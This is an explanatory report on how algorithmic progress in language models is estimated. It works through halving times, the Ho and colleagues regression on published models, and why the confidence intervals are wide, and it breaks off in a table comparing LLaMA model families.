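# How current are estimates of algorithmic progress in language models? Statistical lag and revision

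## What algorithmic progress means and how it is expressed as a rate

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If one developer trains a language model to a certain standard in 2020, and another reaches the same standard in 2022 with a quarter of the computation, training has become four times more efficient in two years. Researchers express such gains as a rate, either as the number of months in which the required computation halves or as the factor by which efficiency grows each year. Forecasters use the rate to estimate how capable future models will be. The rate also matters to governments, because some of their rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

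The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because it also includes better training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues write in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that their method cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because both reduce the compute needed to reach the same result. For that reason, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, uses the term "software progress". This report uses the older term, which is still common, for both.

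### Training compute and performance

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest training runs so far at probably more than 10^26 FLOP. For language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters that processes one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

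Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which has traditionally used most of the compute, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimates cover only pre-training, but Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A correct pre-training rate can therefore miss a good part of recent progress.

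Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 50 and a loss of about 3.9.

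How fast algorithms appear to have improved, and when, depends on the measure used. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study of language models, notes that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen fairly steadily, whereas context length (the amount of text that a model can take in at once) grew slowly until about 2022 and then very fast.

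### The first measurement, on images

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied a fixed standard to image recognition. Their standard was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later network designs from scratch, mostly with open-source code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched that accuracy.

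AlexNet went through the training images 90 times, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four passes at 0.39 billion operations per image. About 22 times fewer passes and about half the operations per image give a 44-fold reduction in computation. That is roughly five and a half halvings over seven years, and Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

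The 44-fold saving depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through its training data, and if its original developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Adjusting how fast the networks learned during training often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold while hardly affecting final accuracy. The rate of progress also varied by task. The halving time was 17 months for a harder image standard, close to the main result, but six months for English-to-French translation, measured over only three years. Hernandez and Brown thought their method more likely to understate progress than to overstate it, because it counts only the gains made after a model first reaches the standard and so leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible.

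### Effective compute

The same paper combines better algorithms and bigger training runs in one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If a training run uses ten times as much compute as one in the reference year, and algorithms have become four times more efficient since, its effective compute is 40 times larger. Hernandez and Brown ask the reader to imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018. Between those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and the efficiency of training to AlexNet's level of performance rose 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

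The halving time of the compute needed for a fixed performance is also the doubling time of effective compute, and authors use the two expressions interchangeably. However, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes two questions that people often treat as one: how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the models of 2024, and how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 need to match the models of 2020. The answers agree only if a new technique saves the same share of compute at every size of training run. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) point to strong scale dependence for some major techniques, meaning that the saving grows or shrinks with the size of the run.

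### From a halving time to a yearly factor

Some authors state the rate in months and others as "N times a year". Converting between them takes one line. If the compute needed today is C and the halving time is H months, the compute needed after t months is C × 2^(−t/H). Setting t to 12 gives the yearly factor:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / H)

A halving time of eight months means that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. The halving time H, in months, is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so a threefold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months.

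| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 59% |
| 12 months | 2× | 50% |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 40% |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 35% |
| 6 months | 4× | 25% |
| 4 months | 8× | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 64× | 1.6% |

Expressing the rate as a percentage causes confusion because a 16-month halving time means that efficiency grows by about 68% a year, while the compute needed for a fixed result falls by only 41% a year. Mistaking the 68% for a cut in compute would imply a threefold yearly gain in efficiency instead of the actual 1.7-fold gain. Differences in the rate also compound. Over five years, a 16-month halving time cuts the required compute about 13-fold, and an eight-month halving time cuts it about 180-fold.

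### A statistical estimate and its interval

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also used ImageNet but calculated the halving time at several accuracy levels, because the result depended too much on which level was chosen. This time only the network's first guess counted. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy. At 88%, close to the best results of the time, it was 0.67 months, which would mean efficiency rising more than 200,000-fold a year. The halving time is shorter at higher accuracy because early designs can reach a low level with somewhat more compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach the level of recent ones.

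Their alternative was to fit one equation to more than a hundred published image classifiers, using each model's accuracy, year, training data and estimated compute. In the equation, accuracy rises with effective compute and effective data, and effective compute has this form:

log(effective compute) = constant + a × (year − 2012) + b × log(training compute)

Here a is what one year of better algorithms adds, and b is what each unit increase in the natural log of compute adds. Better algorithms add as much as a doubling of compute after t years, when a × t = b × ln 2, so the doubling time is (b / a) × ln 2. With Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimates of 0.159 for a and 0.154 for b, this is about eight months. They report 8.95 months, an average over many repetitions of the fit, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

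A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance in the data could have moved an estimate. If researchers could gather fresh data many times and repeat the calculation each time, about 95 of every 100 such intervals would contain the true value. No one can gather a fresh history of computer vision, so Erdil and Besiroglu used bootstrapping, which meant drawing new datasets at random from the one they had, refitting the equation to each and measuring how much the results varied. Their interval runs from a factor of about 1.4 per year to about 10. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, a factor of about 1.7 per year, lies inside it, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu still think the older rate is too slow, partly because AlexNet set an easy standard.

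The interval accounts for chance in the data, but not for a wrong equation or for selection bias, which arises when developers choose their compute based on algorithm quality that the analyst cannot see. The equation also assumes a single rate of improvement for the whole period. Erdil and Besiroglu would have liked to estimate each year separately, but they had too few models per year, and most of those came from the later years. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. Their nine-month figure is a kind of average over about a decade.

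### Rates, levels and dates

The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast training efficiency grows, and the level is how efficient training is at a given date compared with a reference year. A halving time of sixteen months is a rate, and "44 times less compute than in 2012" is a level. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months. They extrapolate that improvements in pre-training algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. A small error in the rate becomes a large one in the level. Over nine years, a halving time of exactly eight months gives a factor of about 11,600, while seven and a half months gives about 21,600. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000 figure and note that they never directly observe a gain of even 10,000 in their data.

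Judging whether a given stock of chips could train a certain model today requires knowing the level of progress, while a projection for 2028 also requires the rate from now on. The level can reach a record high in a year when the rate is falling, because slower progress still raises it.

Every published figure also has several dates attached to it: the years in which developers released the models in the dataset (the data window), the date the study was published, and the date somebody uses the number. These dates can be far apart. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that algorithmic efficiency had improved roughly two- to sixfold per year, citing "a 2024 study". That study, by Ho and colleagues, covers models from 2012 to 2023. The most recent model behind the number was therefore more than two years old, which a reader could not tell from the 2026 publication date alone.

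Older figures also remain in use. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (March 2026) includes a projection at Hernandez and Brown's 16-month rate, which is based on image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. The curve's label, "historical", is fair, but the curve extends into the future.

Other papers use several rates at once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to ten. It also cites an estimate of about six times a year for algorithms in modern models, which would raise the product to 22.5. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, drawn from work that appeared between 2024 and 2026. This is equivalent to a halving time of between two and seven and a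 half months. Differences in method account for some of the spread, and differences in the years each study covers may account for some of the rest. A claim that "efficiency now improves N times a year" is therefore unclear unless it states which period N describes.

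## How a regression on published models yields a rate

The eight-month halving time for language models comes from a regression, which finds the values of a formula's unknown constants that bring its predictions closest to real data. Ho and colleagues took a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text, added the model's publication date, and fitted the result to models from 2012 to 2023. The fitted constants give the yearly drop in loss for models of a given size, and some algebra converts that into a halving time.

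### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models, most of them from some 200 papers, and tested 25 of the models themselves. Each model had a perplexity score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or the Penn Treebank. Both WikiText collections contain Wikipedia articles and share the same test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger vocabulary and training set. The Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text, mainly newspaper articles. Researchers have reported perplexity on these texts for many years, so the dataset can include both a small network from 2012 and a large model from 2022.

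The regression required each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size in tokens. Many papers leave out at least one of these, and around 231 models remained. Ho and colleagues also excluded some models they expected to follow different scaling rules, such as models that look up passages in a store of text while predicting and models that learn from the output of a larger one.

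A single paper can report many versions of nearly the same model. The paper on OPT, a family of language models, supplied 14. Treating these as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is, so the main fit uses at most three models per paper. This limit removed about 50 models according to the study's main text and about 35 according to its appendix. As a check, Ho and colleagues kept all the models and estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper. The correlation was about 0.45, and the halving time was 4.5 months, compared with 6.1 in the main fit, a difference well within their margin of error.

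The dataset has 103 transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and 127 models of other kinds, mostly recurrent networks, which process text one token after another. Among the models with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs today use at least 10,000 times the upper end of that range. About 13% of the models had trained on the test text itself, which inflates their scores. A fit to the 85% that had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text gave 5.7 months, so training on the test text hardly affects the rate.

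### The formula

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the one that Ho and colleagues use in 2022, together with a language model named Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the extra loss from limited model size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.083 for α, doubling N cuts the size term by about 6%.

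Because the formula adds the two terms, a huge model trained on little text still has a high loss. A formula based on total compute alone would rate a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as equal to a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, since the product of parameters and tokens is the same. Ho and colleagues tried such a formula, got halving times of one to five months and rejected the formula as unrealistic.

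They brought in time by supposing that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data. A model from year Y performs as if it had more of both than it really has, compared with a model from a reference year Y0:

N_eff = N × exp(α′ × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(β′ × (Y − Y0))

N_eff and D_eff are the effective parameters and effective data, and α′ and β′ are their yearly growth rates. Putting them into the scaling law in place of N and D gives the formula for the regression:

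L = E + (A / N^α_param) × exp(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β_data) × exp(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

Here α_param and β_data are the exponents written as α and β in the original law. The new constants α_year and β_year set how much each term shrinks per year when model size and data stay the same. Each is the product of a growth rate and an exponent, so α_year = α′ × α_param and β_year = β′ × β_data.

Before fitting, Ho and colleagues gave each of the three benchmarks its own A and B, because a model's loss differs between texts, but kept the exponents and yearly terms common to all three. They also dropped E, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. When they put E back in as a test, the estimate was zero for WikiText-103 and about −0.1 for WikiText-2, although a loss cannot be negative. The halving time in that test was 5.4 months, close to the 6.1 months without E. They warn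 against using the fitted exponents to decide how large a model or dataset should be.

### From the constants to a halving time

Effective data doubles when exp((β_year / β_data) × T) equals 2. Solving for T gives the doubling time of effective data, and the same step for parameters gives the doubling time of effective model size:

T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2

T_N = (α_param / α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A growth rate is inversely proportional to a doubling time, so the doubling time of effective compute is:

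T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

Suppose, for illustration, that effective parameters double every 40 months and effective data every 10.5 months. Then 1/40 + 1/10.5 is about 0.120, so the compute halving time T_C is about 8.3 months. A year later, matching a model with 10 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens would take about 8.1 billion parameters and 450 billion tokens. Compute would fall from 6 × 10^22 to about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 37% of the original. Most of the saving comes from data, and the slower gain in parameters shortens the halving time by only about two months.

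The actual estimates in the final version of the study are 0.030 for β_data and 0.038 for β_year. Doubling the training data cuts the data term by about 2.1%, while one year of progress cuts it by about 3.7%. A year of progress is therefore worth about 1.8 doublings of data, which makes T_D about 6.6 months. For parameters, α_year is −0.001, which is practically zero, so nearly all the measured progress is in the data term. The formulas give a T_C of about 6.6 months from these rounded values, and Ho and colleagues report a median of 6.1 months over many repetitions of the fit.

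The regression estimates total progress more reliably than it estimates how that progress divides between parameters and data. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 1,000 resampled datasets, α_year and β_year moved in opposite directions, so a fit with more progress in parameters had less in data. The sum of the two coefficients was positive in about 95% of the fits. The results therefore don't establish that researchers learned to use data better but learned nothing about using parameters.

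The data term also includes gains from better text, because each token then teaches the model more. Ho and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its developers included Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training dataset of the same size. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change was worth more than three years of progress. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a result that, on a naive reading, credits better data with most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. It warns against that reading, arguing that research on the models themselves mainly made it possible to use more compute.

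The result also depends on how one counts D. Some researchers pass the same text through a model hundreds of times, and each pass improves the model less than the one before. Ho and colleagues tried five ways of counting, including the size of the dataset, the total number of tokens the model processed, and that total discounted for repetition. The five median halving times ranged from 1.7 to 6.1 months. For simplicity, Ho and colleagues chose dataset size, which gives the slowest rate.

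The formula for T_C assumes a split of the savings between parameters and data that a developer might not choose. Ho and colleagues therefore calculated the rate a second way. They used the fitted formula to find how far the lowest possible loss falls when the compute budget doubles, then calculated how long algorithmic progress would take to produce the same fall. The result was again 6.1 months.

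### Choosing among 90 versions of the formula

The scaling law doesn't specify how time should enter the formula or which constants the three benchmarks should share, so Ho and colleagues wrote 15 versions. Some allow progress only in parameters or only in data, some let the yearly gains differ between benchmarks, and others let the exponents change over time. They fitted each version with six strengths of regularisation, giving 90 specifications. Regularisation is a penalty that pulls the constants towards zero, which makes the formula less likely to fit noise.

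Ho and colleagues compared these specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation. The procedure removes one language model from the dataset, fits the formula to the others, predicts the missing model's loss and records the error, then repeats this for every model. A specification that overfits does badly because the model it has to predict was left out of the fit. Ho and colleagues also ran a few specifications for comparison only, including two with no algorithmic progress. The table gives the lowest average squared error for seven of the specifications, using the best regularisation strength for each. All seven have separate constants A and B for each benchmark.

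| Specification | Algorithmic progress | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model 10 | Yearly gains differ between benchmarks | 0.042 |
| Model 13 | Yearly gains, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.044 |
| Model 9 | Yearly gain in parameters only | 0.046 |
| Model 7 | Yearly gains in parameters and data | 0.047 |
| Model 8 | Yearly gain in data only | 0.047 |
| Model 17 | None, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.057 |
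| Model 16 | None | 0.063 |

Model 10 predicted best, but Ho and colleagues chose model 7 because they judged the difference in error to be small, and because model 7 has fewer constants and yields one rate of progress instead of one per benchmark. Models 8 and 9 do about as well as model 7, which is further evidence that one cannot tell from the dataset whether progress came through parameters or through data. The study's text still ranks model 7 ahead of model 13, which was correct in the first version of March 2024, but model 13 has a slightly lower error in the final figures.

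The choice of statistical model affects the rate. Model 7 gives a median halving time of 6.1 months. When Ho and colleagues pooled the halving times from the different model versions, using the best regularisation strength for each, the median was 7.5 months. The "approximately every 8 months" in their summary is closer to the pooled figure. Both medians and the ranges around them changed between the first version of the paper and the final one. In its own account of the study, Epoch AI lists the choice of statistical model as a substantial source of uncertainty and expects little improvement without more and better data.

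Model 7's predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' loss (an R² of about 0.91). Most of this comes from size, data and the differences between benchmarks, so it is not strong support for the rate. Judging by the errors in the table, a formula with no algorithmic progress would reach an R² of about 0.88. The prediction errors are also large compared with the effect the regression has to detect. An average squared error of 0.047 means that predictions of the loss are typically off by about 0.22, or roughly a quarter in perplexity, which is equivalent to more than two years of algorithmic progress.

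Leave-one-out cross-validation is also limited when the data are ordered in time. When Ho and colleagues removed a model from 2018, the rest of the dataset still included models from 2016 and 2021, so the formula only had to fill a gap between known points. A forecast of next year's training efficiency has no later models to draw on. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) calls leave-one-out estimates overly optimistic for such tasks, because later observations help to predict earlier ones. It recommends instead fitting the formula to the data up to a given date and testing it on what came afterwards.

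Christoph Bergmeir describes a similar procedure in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods. The analyst holds back the end of a series, predicts it, then adds the held-back observations one at a time to the data used for fitting, predicting again after each addition. For language models, the analyst would fit model 7 to everything up to the end of 2020, predict the models of 2021, and repeat this a year later. Ho and colleagues selected their formula without such a test. Their R² of 0.91 therefore indicates that the formula describes 2012 to 2023 reasonably well, but does not measure how well it would have predicted the years after any given date, including 2023. A smaller problem is that the models used to predict a left-out model may include up to two from the same paper, which makes the prediction easier.

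### What the formula takes for granted

The publication date is the formula's only proxy for the quality of algorithms. Model 7, like Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for images, has a single rate, so it spreads progress evenly from 2012 to 2023. If most of the gains had come in a burst around 2017, the fit would still return a steady rate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot give reliable information about shorter periods.

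The formula also predicts the same loss for any two models with the same publication date, size and amount of data, whoever trained them. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that, taken literally, this rules out one AI company having better algorithms than another company or a university in the same year. The note therefore treats the formula as an average from which individual laboratories can differ, which leaves room for selection bias.

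The regression also assumes that the scaling law Hoffmann and colleagues derived for transformers applies to the whole dataset, more than half of which consists of other designs. Ho and colleagues think this does little harm, since recurrent networks also follow scaling laws and the different specifications of the regression give broadly similar rates. They tried fitting the formula to the non-transformers alone, but with about half the data the result was too noisy to use. Their fitted exponents are also much smaller, with loss falling roughly as compute to the power of 0.05, whereas the exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' law is about 0.3. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the range of compute in their data, where different scaling laws have similar slopes. The halving time is a ratio of an exponent to a yearly term, so an error in the exponent changes the estimated rate unless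 the yearly term shifts with it.

Changes in testing practice can also look like progress. Splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words lowered the perplexity of one recurrent network by about 30%, with no other design change. Ho and colleagues expect this to exaggerate progress around the time the first GPT models appeared, when developers switched. The effect on the overall rate seems small, since a version of the formula that allows for vocabulary size gave an estimate of 5.5 months. They did not control for the length of text a model can take into account. They roughly calculate that growth in this length alone could lower loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress does. Whether to count longer contexts as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition.

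### The 22,000-fold gain

The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the pooled doubling time of 7.5 months over nine years. Ho and colleagues started in 2014, the year of the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute. They estimate that physical compute doubled about every six months and grew about a million-fold over the same period, although a doubling time of exactly six months would give only about 260,000-fold growth. Multiplying the million by 22,000 gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Measured in doublings, slightly under two-thirds of that rise came from physical compute.

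The dataset holds no direct observation of a 22,000-fold saving, partly because hardly anyone trained language models on enough compute in 2014. Observing one would require, for example, a 2014 model that used 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP and a 2023 model that matched it with 10^18. Ho and colleagues accept this explanation but add that the missing observations still cast doubt on extending the trend across so many years.

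The innovations they could measure separately account for only a small part of the total. They estimate that the transformer was equivalent to about 9.6 times more compute, and that better advice from Hoffmann and colleagues on how to divide compute between model size and data was equivalent to between 1.25 and 1.6 times more. Together these account for a factor of about 15 at most, leaving a factor of more than 1,000 to other improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues instead that the savings from these two innovations grow with the size of the training run, so they could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. It also argues that rising compute may explain more of the measured progress than the passing of time does.

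Ho and colleagues also warn that the 22,000 figure does not account for how algorithmic gains depend on scale. Some recent techniques may give no benefit at the scale of ten years ago, and recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers in small training runs.

Direct comparisons over shorter periods give slower rates. Ho and colleagues looked for models that reached about the same perplexity as Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and found that the compute needed had halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later transformer, it had halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, those rates would compound to gains of about 600-fold and 90-fold. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these comparisons, because the result depends on which model is chosen as the standard and the compute used is known for few later models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) later checked its own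 estimates with a similar comparison, using models that match earlier capabilities with less compute. On the 22,000 figure, Ho and colleagues conclude that their work gives no compelling evidence that extremely small models can be trained to match much larger ones, even with every modern technique.

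## Why the estimates need years of data and still have wide intervals

Ho and colleagues' main fit gives a halving time of 6.1 months with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, so training efficiency grew by a factor of between 2 and 12 a year. The interval is wide even though the fit covers eleven years of models, and this matters to anyone who uses the rate as an input to other calculations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating AI progress without more computing hardware or more human researchers. They could in 49% of simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates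 also disagree more about this rate than about any other input, by a factor of about ten.

### How precision depends on the length of the window

Suppose an analyst has a set of models that all reach the same performance, and plots the natural logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date. If algorithms improve, the points drift downwards, and the steepness of the line through them is the rate of progress. A threefold yearly gain appears as a fall of about 1.1 a year, because the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. The points do not lie exactly on the line, since some developers train more efficiently than others and compute estimates contain errors. Let s be the typical distance of a point from the line. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical amount by which chance alone would shift it, is:

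SE = s / √(sum of (t − t_mean)²)

Here t is the release date of each model and t_mean is the average date. If r models appear each year, evenly spread over T years, there are r × T models and the variance of their dates is T²/12. The sum is therefore r × T³ / 12, and the formula becomes:

SE = √12 × s / (√r × T^1.5)

The power is 1.5 because a longer window adds models, which lowers the error in proportion to √T, and spreads them further apart in time, which lowers it in proportion to T. Doubling the length of the window cuts the error by 65%, compared with 29% for doubling the number of models per year.

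The table assumes 20 models a year and an s of 1. Ho and colleagues' limit of three models per paper leaves roughly 180 models over eleven years, or about 16 a year, which is close to 20. An s of 1 means that models with the same date and performance typically differ in compute by a factor of about 2.7. The typical prediction error in Ho and colleagues' fit, 0.22 in the loss, gives a rough check on this. Loss in the fit falls approximately as compute to the power of 0.05, so at a loss of 4 the error is equivalent to a threefold difference in compute, or an s of 1.1. But if a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, the same error equals about two years of progress, which would put s above 2. The table's figures are therefore somewhat optimistic.

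| Length of window | Standard error of the slope | 95% interval around a measured threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.77 | 0.7× to 14× |
| 3 years | 0.15 | 2.2× to 4.0× |
| 5 years | 0.07 | 2.6× to 3.4× |

A yearly gain below 1 would mean that training became less efficient.

By the same formula, 16 models a year over eleven years would give a standard error of about 0.02 and a halving time between roughly 5.9 and 6.3 months. The published interval is many times wider, so most of its width must come from things the formula leaves out.

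### Few usable models, and fewer old ones

Epoch AI attributes the wide intervals mainly to a shortage of high-quality data. For each model, an analyst needs a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute. Training compute is often unknown. Capability measures that work over many years are also hard to find, because models soon score close to the maximum on most tests, which then no longer distinguish between them. Ho and colleagues therefore relied on perplexity.

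*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around short-lived tests by putting 38 of them on a common scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. But data are still scarce for estimating how much capability rises with compute alone, which requires models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. Only three model families had enough data for this, with four models in each.

Very small samples can produce absurd estimates. According to Epoch AI, directly comparing the few models that reached the same capability sometimes gives rates of progress as high as 30,000-fold a year.

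The formula above also assumes an even spread of dates, but Ho and colleagues describe their data as relatively sparse before 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the 180 models date from 2012 to 2016 and the rest from 2017 to 2022. The standard error would be only about 15% larger than with an even spread. However, a model's influence on the slope grows with the square of its distance from the average date, so the older fifth would have more than half of the total influence. A few errors among those 36 models, which all predate the transformer, could change the estimated trend noticeably.

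### Inconsistent tests

Two teams can report different perplexities for the same model on the same text. Ho and colleagues tried to include only comparable results, but papers often left out details of the procedure, so they could not always check. One such detail is how the tester prepares the text. WikiText-103 contains traces of an earlier step that split it into words, and undoing this step improved one model's perplexity by about 10%. Another is stride, which is how far the tester moves the model's context window at each step through a text too long to fit in it. Longer strides save computation but leave some tokens with little text before them, which can raise perplexity by around 10%. Letting a model adapt to the text during the test sometimes has a similarly large effect.

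Each of these differences has about the same effect as a year of algorithmic progress. Random differences increase s and widen the interval. If testing habits became more favourable over the years, the differences would instead raise the estimated rate, and the interval would not reflect this bias. Ho and colleagues expect most of the differences to act as noise, and argue that average testing practice cannot plausibly have changed enough from one year to the next to explain a 10% yearly fall in perplexity.

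### Several models from one paper

Models from the same paper usually share a team, a codebase and a testing procedure, so if one of them does better than the formula predicts, the others probably do too. Ho and colleagues put the correlation between their errors at about 0.45. A standard formula in survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that a group of m related ones is worth:

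independent equivalent = m / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.45 between models from the same paper, the 14 models in the OPT paper provide about as much information as two independent models, and three models from one paper provide about as much as 1.6. The effective number of models per year is therefore smaller than the actual number, even after the limit of three per paper. The most information is lost about the trend over time, because models from one paper share a date. Several sizes of the same design are still useful for estimating how a model's loss depends on its size.

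When Ho and colleagues kept all the models and allowed for the correlation, the 90% interval for the halving time was 1.5 to 9.9 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain every year. They are sceptical of the shortest halving times in their main intervals too, and say they report them for transparency.

### Compute and date rise together

The simple plot of compute against date works only for models that perform equally well. A regression on models of all levels has to estimate both the effect of more compute and the effect of a later date, but later models have nearly always used more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year.

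Suppose every developer used exactly four times more compute each year, and the loss fell by 0.10 a year. If the extra compute accounted for 0.07 of that drop, better algorithms accounted for 0.03. If it accounted for only 0.04, they accounted for 0.06. The data would fit both explanations equally well, however many models there were. Telling the two explanations apart requires models that depart from the trend, such as a small model trained late or an unusually large one trained early.

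Real developers do not move in perfect step, so an analyst can separate the two effects, but at a price. When a regression has two explanatory variables, the correlation between them, ρ, multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by:

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 between date and the logarithm of compute multiplies the standard error by about 2.3. For a five-year window, this raises the standard error from 0.07 to 0.16 and widens the 95% interval around a threefold yearly gain from 2.6–3.4 to 2.2–4.1. A correlation of 0.99 would multiply the standard error by about 7.

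Because compute grows steadily, its correlation with date is also stronger over longer periods. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and models of the same date typically differ from the trend by a factor of about seven, the correlation is roughly 0.5 over three years, 0.7 over five and nearly 0.9 over nine. Extending the window still makes the estimate more precise, but by less than the T^1.5 in the formula suggests. The correlation would be weaker in a dataset that included many small models from universities, and stronger in one limited to the largest models of each year.

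*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately, within families of models that share one training recipe. This keeps gains due to compute from being attributed to date, but the whole result then depends on a number estimated from a dozen models.

### Why the intervals are lopsided

A halving time is inversely proportional to the rate of progress, so a symmetric interval for the rate becomes a lopsided interval for the halving time. Suppose the rate is 1.1 ± 0.5 a year in natural-log units. The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 divided by the rate, which gives a central value of 7.6 months and an interval from 5.2 to 13.9 months. The interval extends 2.4 months below the central value and 6.3 months above it. As the lower limit of the rate approaches zero, the upper limit of the halving time grows without bound.

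The rate is also a ratio. In the regression on published models, it is the yearly improvement in loss divided by the improvement from a given increase in compute or data. The denominator is small and uncertain, and underestimating it changes the result more than overestimating it by the same amount.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a simple worked case. It assumes that a model's capability score is k times the natural logarithm of its training compute, plus a term b that rises as algorithms improve. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore:

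yearly factor = exp(yearly rise in b / k)

The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. With the same rise in b, the factor would be about 4 if k were 0.05 larger and about 12 if k were 0.05 smaller.

Uncertainty in k affects the result twice, because b is the part of capability that compute does not explain. With a smaller k, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more, so b is larger. Dividing by the smaller k then increases the result again. Meta's three families of LLaMA models show how much this matters.

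| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

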